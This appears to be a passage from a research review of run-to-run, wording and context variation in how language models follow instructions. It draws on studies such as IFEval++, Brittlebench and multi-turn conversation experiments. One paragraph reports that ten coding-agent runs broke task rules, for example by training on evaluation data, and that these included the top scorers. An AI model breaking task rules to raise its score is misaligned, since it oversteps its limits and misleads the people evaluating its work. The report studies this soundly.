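Wang finds that if a model's average accuracy is p, its success probabilities on individual questions roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts many questions near 0 or 1 and some in between. Under this distribution, differences between runs account for exactly half of the variance in single responses (calculated for this reference), somewhat more than on IFEval. This share should fall as models improve, because more accurate models had fewer questions in between. All of these data come from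 tests of correct answers, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of evaluation, which would include instruction following.

### Runs and prompts in the same study

A study has to vary both runs and prompts to compare their effects directly. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for possible uses of a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times on every model, producing 12,000 responses. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and a program counted the ideas.

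| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Differences between models don't affect a developer who has already chosen one. With those differences excluded, differences between runs account for 18% of the remaining variance in originality and 69% in the number of ideas (calculated for this reference). The same responses can therefore lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about sampling, depending on which property they measure.

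The design explains part of this contrast. Each response's originality score is an average over nearly 50 ideas, which cancels much of the randomness in individual ideas. Only some of the ten prompts are rewordings, while others add an example, a creative persona or a request to reason step by step, which is likely to affect originality more than a paraphrase would. The number of ideas is closer to the properties IFEval checks, but the prompts were not designed to control it, so the result shows how much models vary when the number is left open. The number would probably vary less if a prompt asked for exactly 20 ideas.

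### pass^k and outcome consistency

An average pass rate says little about whether a user can rely on a model every time. Agent researchers often report *pass^k*, the probability that k runs of the same prompt all succeed, alongside *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of them does. For a prompt with success probability p,

pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark averages these values over its prompts. The invented run-dependent model, which complies on 80% of runs whatever the prompt, has a pass@5 of almost 100% and a pass^5 of only 33%. For the fixed-failure model, both are 80%. They are also both 80% for the wording-dependent model as long as each instruction keeps one wording. A gap between pass@k and pass^k is therefore a sign of run-to-run variation specifically.

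Raising a prompt's observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If a prompt succeeds on four of five runs, this method gives a pass^3 of 0.8^3, or 0.51. An unbiased estimate is the share of all three-run subsets that contain only successes. Four of the ten subsets qualify, so the estimate is 0.40.

The outcome-consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, summarizes the same information in one number. Two of its properties, both calculated for this reference, affect how to read their results. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success in each run scores 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0. High accuracy limits inconsistency here too, so an agent with 90% average accuracy cannot score below 0.64.

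Even so, scores were low for all 15 models in their study, which ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Pass@k and pass^k differed clearly. The newest models were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order.

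Faulty scoring is unlikely to explain this. When the researchers removed 24 τ-bench tasks with errors such as wrong answer keys, accuracy rose but consistency did not reliably improve. Some of it may come from the live web pages in GAIA tasks, which can change between runs.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, controlled the test conditions more tightly. They paired three coding agents with two open-weight models and had each pairing improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each pairing ran 52 times with the same prompt, data and computing budget. They scored each finished program by the probability that it would rank a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the averages of the six pairings. Running a finished program again changed its score by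 only about 0.0002, so the variation came from the agents' work, not the scoring. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

The same experiment also tests compliance directly. All 312 runs received the same written task rules, which restricted the data the program could learn from, and 302 runs obeyed them. The other ten broke the rules, for example by training on the evaluation data, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs.

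### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all run-to-run variation, because the calculation that determines the most likely token can vary. Computers round the result of each addition to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

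A language model adds up enormous quantities of such numbers for every token. A server with many users processes their requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't change the text, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the response then continues from a different word.

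Agents can magnify such differences because each step builds on the previous ones. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent configurations on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation of scores between runs exceeded 1.5 percentage points. If the problems vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points means that about 22% of the pass-or-fail results change from one run to the next (calculated for this reference).

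Scores at temperature zero can also be a misleading guide to performance at other settings. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, IFEval scores were 1.4 to 3.4 points higher when the model always chose the most likely token than on average at temperature 0.7. Many current models don't offer temperature zero. Rabanser and colleagues had to leave reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, at their providers' default settings.

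### Measuring test-retest reliability

The runs in a retest should differ only by chance. Lin recommends a separate session for each run, so that no conversation history carries over, and an API that lets the researcher select an exact model version. Web interfaces may add memory or custom instructions without the researcher noticing. Stored responses are another problem, as Anand's study of judge models found, and Lin suggests avoiding them by adding a unique identifier to every prompt. The identifier slightly changes the context, so turning off storage is better where possible.

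Lin suggests between 5 and 100 runs, or enough to reach a chosen precision. For a compliance probability near 0.5, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs of a single prompt. Near 0.9 it takes about 35 (calculated for this reference). An average over a whole benchmark needs far fewer runs per prompt, provided the researcher keeps the result for every prompt. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate of prediction noise based only on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on the individual questions.

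The usual summary of such data is the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC. Its simplest version, ICC(1), treats the runs as interchangeable, which suits language models because the third run of one prompt has nothing special in common with the third run of another. With k runs per prompt,

ICC(1) = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (k − 1) MS_within)

where MS_between is the mean square between prompts and MS_within the mean square between runs of the same prompt. The coefficient is 1 if every prompt gives the same result each time and about 0 if prompts differ no more than chance would produce. It estimates the test-retest correlation of the previous section, so 1 minus the ICC is the share of variance due to runs. For the eight prompts in the worked example, the formula gives 0.42. The separate components gave 0.44, a slight difference that arises because ICC(1) ignores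 which prompts share an instruction.

The largest retest in these sources comes from survey research. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) asked language models to fill in a 68-item workplace questionnaire in the role of particular Lithuanian employees, whose profiles came from a real survey. To measure reliability, they had 31 models answer 20 times for each of the same 30 employees. The ICC ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of 0.87. Twenty-three models scored at least 0.78, a published figure for people who answer the same questionnaire twice.

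These results suggest that sampling is not always the main source of variance. Runs contributed a median of only about 13% of it. The average answer to an item differed by 0.05 points between two repeats, but by 0.26 points between the Lithuanian and English versions of the questionnaire. However, two features of the study favour a high ICC. Scale scores combine several items, which cancels some of the noise, and the employees had deliberately different profiles, which increases the variance between them. The study also shows that reliable answers are not necessarily valid, since a simple classifier could distinguish every model's answers from those of real people almost perfectly.

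### Immediate reruns and reruns weeks later

Unlike a person, a fixed language model doesn't change between test and retest, but a company may update the model it offers under a given name without announcing it. Lin considers these silent updates the greatest threat to reproducibility. Server software, safety filters and hidden system prompts can also change.

The date of testing is therefore a separate facet, which psychometricians call the *occasion*. It adds two variance components: σ²(o), which is large if the model complies with everything more often in one month than in another, and σ²(io), which is large if compliance rises for some instructions and falls for others. An ICC from a single session counts σ²(io) as a stable difference between prompts, the mistake Lee and Harris describe for exams taken in one sitting.

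A researcher can separate differences between occasions from differences between runs by repeating the same prompts several times in each of two periods. If two runs of a prompt disagree 10% of the time within a period and 16% of the time across periods, sampling explains the 10%, and the extra six points come from something that changed between the periods. An open-weight model on the researcher's own hardware can serve as a control because nobody can update it remotely. If its results also shift, the cause is probably the test setup.

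Immediate reruns cannot reveal such changes. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka completed their 312 runs in two days and had no record of which build of each model the hosting services were using. They later compared one of these models with a larger one from the same family, which they had tested a day later. A change at the hosting service overnight would have looked like a difference between the two models. After a longer wait, a model may no longer be available. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not retest four models in a later condition because the hosting service had withdrawn them or restricted access.

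### High agreement with a coefficient near zero

Retest coefficients become hard to interpret when a model almost always complies. Suppose that a model has a 0.99 probability of complying with every prompt. Two runs then agree with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.98. This sounds like excellent reliability, but two unrelated lists of verdicts with the same pass rate would agree just as often. *Cohen's kappa* is a common measure of agreement that corrects for this:

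κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0. The ICC is also 0 because no prompt is more likely to fail than any other.

At high pass rates, both coefficients are also very sensitive to small changes (all values calculated for this reference).

| Pass rate | Agreement expected by chance | κ if runs agree one percentage point more often |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.02 |
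| 80% | 68.0% | 0.03 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.11 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 0.51 |

On a benchmark the size of IFEval, one percentage point is about five prompts. At a 99% pass rate, changing five verdicts can move the coefficient from 0 to about 0.5.

A coefficient of 0 at this pass rate means that the rare failures are equally likely on any prompt, not that the model is erratic. If the same 1% of prompts failed every time, agreement would be 100% and the coefficient would be 1, but users would still see one failure in a hundred. A retest should report both the rate of disagreement between runs, which shows how often results change, and the coefficient, which shows how much failures concentrate on particular prompts.

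Runs can agree often simply because most of them comply. In the flight-delay experiment, about 97% of runs obeyed the data rules. Even if every run had the same risk of about 3% of breaking them, two runs picked at random would agree on compliance about 94% of the time.

### Recent agents that vary little

Some recent agents appear to be much steadier than those Rabanser and colleagues tested. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. At its low reasoning setting, the model averaged 90.8%, with a spread of plus or minus 1.8 points, and the researchers describe repeated evaluations as stable.

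If an agent had a 90.8% chance of success on every task, its accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, more than the reported 1.8 points. If the reported figure is also a standard deviation and tasks either pass or fail, two runs would disagree on only about 3% of tasks, compared with a maximum of 17% at this accuracy (all calculated for this reference). This suggests that most of the remaining failures recur on the same tasks, as in the fixed-failure model.

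However, five runs are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is about 1.1 to 5.2 points, which includes the 4.1 points that pure run-to-run variation would produce. Aggarwal and colleagues also gave partial credit for incomplete tasks, which would reduce the variation between runs even if the number of fully completed tasks changed. The results for each task on each of the five runs would answer the question far better than the spread of the average.

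## The case that wording is the main source

The case for wording rests on evidence that language models respond to the surface form of a prompt as well as its meaning. Rerunning the same prompt cannot show how the model would have responded to different phrasing.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. These changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to Faghih, Cheng and colleagues in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026). The typical change was smaller, and the models tested are now old. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues argued in *State of What Art?* (2024) that researchers should evaluate models on several prompts instead of one. More recent studies cover newer models, and one tests instruction following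 directly.

### Ten versions of each IFEval prompt

Dong and colleagues extended IFEval into IFEval++ by having a language model write nine variants of the prompt in each of its 541 test cases, which makes ten prompts per case. Three variants rephrase the original. Three add a "distractor", an extra constraint that is compatible with the original ones but isn't scored. The last three change the original constraint, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". If a constraint has no adjustable value, as with JSON output, these variants change the task instead.

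A second model, GPT-5-mini, then checked every variant against its scoring code and rejected any that were contradictory, impossible or unsuited to that code. To test this checker, the researchers inserted errors into 3,000 prompts, and it caught 2,997 of them. Accidental errors may be subtler, so the checker could catch a smaller share of those.

Their measure, *reliable@k*, is the share of test cases in which the model passes all k prompts. They tested 46 models at temperature zero, with one response per prompt and strict scoring.

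| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rephrasings | Original and three with distractors | Original and three altered | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 was the most reliable model, and Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop. Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, so these drops don't mean that average accuracy fell. If GPT-5 failed 4.1% of prompts at random, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time (calculated for this reference). Its actual score of 78.4% is higher because its failures cluster in certain cases. But if the same cases had failed in every version, the score would have stayed at 95.9%.

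Only the rephrasings test wording in the sense used here, because a distractor changes the context and a new word limit changes the instruction itself. Rephrasing did the least harm of the three for most models, but the effect was still considerable. Of the cases that each model passed in the original wording, about one in 17 for GPT-5 and more than one in four for Qwen3-0.6B failed in at least one of the three rephrasings (both calculated for this reference). In a separate test that used only rephrasings, scores kept falling until there were about 16 wordings per case. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini looked equally reliable with a few wordings, but GPT-4.1-mini looked more reliable as the number grew.

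Changing the prompts also changed how models compared. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts, with 84.3%, but seventh on all ten, with 61.6%. Two models that scored 91.3% on the originals led it by seven points there, but by less than two on all ten, where they scored about 63%.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the constraint. For six strong models, the average gap between accuracy and reliable@10 was 41 points when the response had to be entirely in capital letters, but only 3 points when it had to include a title in double angle brackets. The researchers suspect that models are poorly trained to recognize which tokens contain lowercase letters.

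In a pilot experiment, the researchers took 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and tried every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, with "at least", "at most" and "around". This produced 10,944 prompts for Qwen3-8B. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many cases fail, even though any response that meets the first limit also meets the second. The new failures must therefore come from the model writing different responses, not from a harder requirement.

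### Ten prompts compared with ten runs

For four models, Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times at temperature 1 and calculated pass^10.

| Model | Original prompt, one run | Original prompt, all ten runs pass | Ten different prompts, all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

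Changing the prompt lowered scores more than rerunning it for all four models, even though sampling at a temperature of 1 allows a lot of random variation. This is good evidence that random sampling is not the whole explanation, but weaker evidence for wording, because six of the nine variants change the context, the task or the requirement. A fair test would compare the four-prompt rephrasing score with pass^4, which the researchers don't report. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rephrasing score is 88.9%. Its pass^4 must be at least 85.6%, its pass^10 score, because passing all four runs is easier than passing all ten, so either the rephrasing score or pass^4 could be higher.

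### What reduces the failures

The researchers tried three remedies. They first retrained Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and its reliable@10 fell slightly. They then trained the same model on new variants of the IFEval prompts, which raised the score from about 35% to more than 45%. This suggests that models can learn to handle small variations, but the training variants came from the same 541 prompts as the test. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so some of the gain may come from training on near-copies of the test prompts.

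More reasoning before the answer usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it hurt Qwen3-32B. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest score of any open model.

Rejection sampling was the most effective remedy. The researchers generated several responses to each prompt at temperature 1 and used a program to pick one that met the constraints. With three responses per prompt, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 52.5% to above Llama 3.3 70B's 71.0%. The gains levelled off at about 12 responses.

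The success of retrying somewhat weakens the case for wording. Retrying would not help the invented wording-dependent model, because its bad wordings fail every time. Many of the prompts that Qwen3-4B failed must therefore have had a compliance probability well above zero. Awkward wording often seems to make compliance less likely but not impossible.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

IFEval++ covers only constraints that a short program can check. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested whether surface changes affect performance more widely. They applied 15 kinds of change, in four groups, to six multiple-choice benchmarks:

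- *Word-level changes* include typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and words that are split or run together.
- *Padding* puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the question.
- *Augmentation* adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- *Paraphrases* by GPT-4o change the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or anything the model chooses.

A change counts as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. A judge model checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes and found only five that broke this rule. The table gives the drop in average accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change in each group.

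| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes reduced every model's performance, and size offered little protection. However, the default settings are harsh. The typo program gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most users would make. It is also questionable whether some of the other changes alter only surface form. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because the model copied the broken words into its code. Padding with quotation marks sometimes pushed Llama 3.1 8B below the level of random guessing, which suggests that the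 scoring program could not extract an answer from many of its responses.

Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher with them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be robust to natural rewording, or that GPT-4o's paraphrases may be easier than the originals because they standardize the language. If the second explanation is right, studies that use model-written paraphrases, including IFEval++, underestimate the effect of variation in human wording.

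Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy but barely reduced its sensitivity to wording. The average drop from three of the most harmful word-level changes shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

### Brittleness scores

To compare sensitivity with difficulty, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the pass-or-fail results for each model and benchmark as Wang does, but with versions of the prompt in place of runs:

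total variance = item variance + prompt variance

Item variance is high if the model gets some questions right in nearly every version and others wrong in nearly every version. Prompt variance is high if the result for the same question changes between versions. A model's *brittleness score* is its prompt variance divided by its total variance, with both summed over benchmarks. A benchmark's score is the same ratio, with both variances summed over models instead.

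Prompt variance made up roughly half of the total variance for most of the open models, large and small, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Its share was above one half on two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA (a set of very difficult science questions). Item difficulty dominated on the other four, TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC.

The researchers attribute the high scores to saturation. Models have become similarly good at the content, so the remaining differences between them come from robustness to phrasing. Guessing could also explain the scores, at least for GPQA. If a model doesn't know the answer to a four-option question and guesses again for each new version of the prompt, all of the variance counts as prompt variance. The model would then really be sensitive to wording, but mainly because it doesn't know the answer.

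The scores also depend on which prompt changes the researchers include. They acknowledge that harsher changes would automatically raise prompt variance, so the scores can be used to compare models within this study but don't measure a fixed property of any model. In this report's terminology, changes such as personas belong to context, so the study's "prompt variance" covers more than paraphrase.

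### Do rewordings change the rankings?

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks changed the ranking most. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the correlations between the old and new rankings for these two changes were 0.63 and 0.67. For paraphrases, the correlations were between 0.84 and 0.89.

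By contrast, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that rankings stayed fairly stable although scores fell. They tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions with five paraphrases each. The two results are compatible. The average accuracy of Lunardi and colleagues' models ranged from 24% to 87%, so a change of a few points seldom reversed their order. In the other study, two of the six open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, were less than two points apart. Lunardi and colleagues also used only paraphrases, which disturb rankings less than padding does.

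Rankings change most when models react differently to the same alteration. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-32B scored 65.1% on the original prompts and Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8%. Augmenting the prompts lowered Qwen's score to 53.7% and raised Llama's to 65.6%. Testing both models on one standard prompt would hide this interaction between model and prompt.

### Stable averages and changing answers

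A small drop in average accuracy can hide large changes in individual results, as with the invented wording-dependent model. Faghih and colleagues looked for this in 13 models, using questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic equivalence checks. People compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

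Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points and never by more than 7.3. Individual results were much less stable. The table compares the result for the original question with the most common result across all wordings.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common result | Questions where the two results differ | Questions with any disagreement between wordings |
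|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |

For Qwen3 1.7B, nearly a quarter of the results changed while accuracy stayed exactly the same, because gains and losses cancelled out. Some of these changes are less serious than they appear. Answers on the factual benchmarks could be correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a change. The values in the last column also increase with the number of wordings, since one disagreement is enough for a result to count as changed.

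Imperfect paraphrases also explain part of the instability. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted as equivalent. The share of questions where the two results differ fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It hardly changed for weaker models such as Llama 3 8B, where it went from 13.7% to 13.1%. The researchers conclude that their findings hold under stricter checks. The overall pattern does, but a third to a half of the apparent effect disappeared for the strongest models.

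In some cases, a model answered up to 30% more of the questions correctly in at least one wording than in the original. The researchers interpret this as knowledge the model has but cannot reliably retrieve. Repeated runs of the original question would probably also have produced some correct answers, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to rewording.

Models also paraphrased each question themselves before answering. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this increased correct answers for six of seven models, but often because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

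### How a rewording changes the next token

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the model's layers update in turn. The final hidden state of the last token determines the probability of every possible next token. Two prompts with the same meaning can therefore lead to different responses if their hidden states differ.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analysed this mathematically. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the next token is y. If the hidden states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation) gives:

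log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient g measures how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then puts a ceiling on the difference:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the model brought equivalent prompts together, the distance ‖h₁ − h₀‖ would approach zero and so would the difference in probabilities. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier brings pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers, but that the language models moved equivalent prompts further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. The gradient became smaller, but not enough to stop the ceiling from rising.

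A high ceiling allows a large difference but doesn't guarantee one, and the approximation is less reliable at large distances. Two other results support the explanation. Within each family, models with higher ceilings also tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When the researchers forced the hidden states of the two prompts to match at one layer, sensitivity consistently fell. They tested only models with up to four billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

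The distances also help explain why typos do more harm than paraphrases. In Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then synonyms. A typo can break a familiar word into unusual tokens, while replacing a few words with synonyms leaves most tokens unchanged.

A small shift in a token's log probability can change the response. An increase of 0.2 raises the token's probability from 50% to about 61%, and a different early token can change all the text after it.

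Dong and colleagues found signs that whether a model complies is partly determined before the response begins. They trained a simple classifier to predict compliance from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. It scored about 0.76 for both Qwen models they tested, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier may have learned which constraints are hard as well as which wordings make compliance less likely. The prompt's familiarity, measured by how well the model could predict its text, predicted compliance no better than chance. This counts against the simple theory that models follow instructions when the phrasing is familiar and fail when it is unusual.

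### The problem of one run per wording

The main weakness of this evidence is that IFEval++, Romanou and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues all used only one response per wording. Two set the temperature to zero to try to remove chance, and the third treated the remaining run-to-run variation as negligible. As the previous section explained, temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical output, and the evidence would still have a more basic problem if it did.

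The invented run-dependent model has a 0.8 probability of complying whatever the wording. At temperature zero, each wording produces one fixed response. A slight change in the prompt can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and with it the rest of the response, so about 80% of wordings might pass and 20% fail. The results would look exactly like those of the wording-dependent model. A developer who then used the model at a normal temperature would find no wording better than any other. Temperature zero makes results easier to repeat, but it can make variation between runs look like variation between wordings.

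Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt variance includes any variation between runs, and describe it as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt changes. The actual effect may be much smaller. Wang's results imply that variation between runs alone can account for half of the variance, about the same as the brittleness score of most open models. The two figures come from different settings, so they don't show that the brittleness scores are mostly noise. But a score of one half is not strong evidence of an effect of wording unless the researchers also rerun the prompts.

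Differences in average accuracy are much more reliable evidence, because random variation largely cancels out over thousands of questions. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the drops of six to nine points from word-level changes, or the gap of about 21 points that Zhan and colleagues found between two phrasings of a word-count request. Liu and Chu avoid random variation altogether by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token, without sampling. These results show that wording can change the probability of success.

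The studies of IFEval++ and of factual and mathematical questions report how often individual results change between paraphrases, but not how often they would change between runs of the same paraphrase. Some of those results would also have changed if the researchers had rerun the same prompts, so the studies don't establish how much of the inconsistency comes from wording.

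## The case that context is the main source

A developer can keep an instruction's wording the same, but the text around it changes with every user and task. Changing that text can also lower average scores much more than paraphrasing the instruction does. Even in IFEval++, adding an unscored constraint hurt most models' performance more than rephrasing did.

Context takes at least five forms: earlier turns of the conversation, other tasks or constraints in the prompt, the prompt's length and the instruction's position in it, the system prompt, and an agent's scaffold. Any of these can lower compliance with every instruction by a similar amount (σ²(c) in the full model) or change which instructions fail (σ²(ic)), or both. A developer can allow for a uniform drop by expecting lower scores everywhere, but if different instructions fail in each context, a test in one context poorly predicts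 results in another.

### One message or several turns

People often reveal what they want gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects models by splitting each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. One maths problem is about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. The first shard asks only how long it will take before he is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards supply the rate, the target and the melting. The other tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, captioning tables and summarizing documents.

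A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. It receives all the shards, and each turn it selects at most one to reveal and rewords it to fit the conversation. The tested model gets no warning that more details will follow. The conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or no shards remain, so it often has several attempts.

The researchers compared these conversations with two conditions that used a single message, containing either the original instruction or a list of all its shards. They ran each of 15 models ten times on every instruction in each condition at temperature 1, which produced over 200,000 conversations. The table gives scores as a percentage of each model's score on the original instructions, averaged over the tasks.

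| Model | All shards in one message | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.1% | 64.5% |
| Average of all 15 | 95.1% | 61.0% |

Rewriting the instruction as a list lowered the score by about 5%, while spreading the same list over several turns lowered it by 39%. The comparison is biased in favour of context, so it does not settle whether context matters more than wording. When the researchers prepared the shards, they discarded any instruction whose score fell by more than a fifth in list form. They did this to remove splits that had lost information, but it also limited how much the rewording could lower the score.

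Another experiment avoids this problem. After the split conversation, the user sent a final message that repeated everything said so far. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 76.6% with this recap, compared with 90.9% when the only message was a list of the shards. GPT-4o-mini averaged 66.5% with the recap and 84.4% with the list. The final message contained nearly the same requirements in both cases, so most of the gap of 14 to 18 points must come from the earlier conversation.

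Having several turns causes trouble when a later detail changes the whole answer, but it is not harmful in itself. When the researchers split a translation task so that each turn added two sentences, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as with the whole document. In coding and maths, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth averaged 30.9%, compared with 64.4% when the first attempt came in the final fifth. Answers also grew longer from one attempt to the next, which suggests that models keep parts of their earlier wrong answers. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to cause a clear loss.

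One of the tasks also includes an ordinary length instruction, to keep summaries to 300 words. Models largely followed it when everything arrived in one message, but often exceeded the limit over several turns. Laban and colleagues do not report how often, and they shortened the long summaries before scoring them, so these failures don't count towards the published drop.

### Aptitude and unreliability

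Laban and colleagues divide the drop into two parts. If S is the set of scores from ten runs of one instruction, on a scale from 0 to 100, then

aptitude: A = 90th percentile of S

unreliability: U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude describes a model's good runs, and unreliability is the distance between its good and bad runs. The researchers calculate both for each instruction and then average them. When the instructions were split across a conversation, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. More capable models were also more reliable when given a single message, but all the models were similarly unreliable over several turns. The researchers conclude that the models mostly lose reliability rather than ability.

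This result is not evidence that random sampling causes the failures, though it is easily mistaken for it. Four of the six tasks are scored only as pass or fail. With ten such scores per instruction and the usual percentile calculation, U is 100 for two to eight passes, 10 for one or nine, and 0 for none or ten. A is 100 for two or more passes.

Suppose a change of context lowers every instruction's compliance probability from 0.95 to 0.6. Average performance falls by 35 points, but aptitude stays near 100 because almost every instruction still passes at least twice. Unreliability rises from about 12 to 96 (calculated for this reference). Context caused the whole change, but the change appears almost entirely as unreliability because the probabilities moved closer to 0.5. The published pattern is therefore what we would expect if context made success less likely but not impossible.

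### What the simulated user adds

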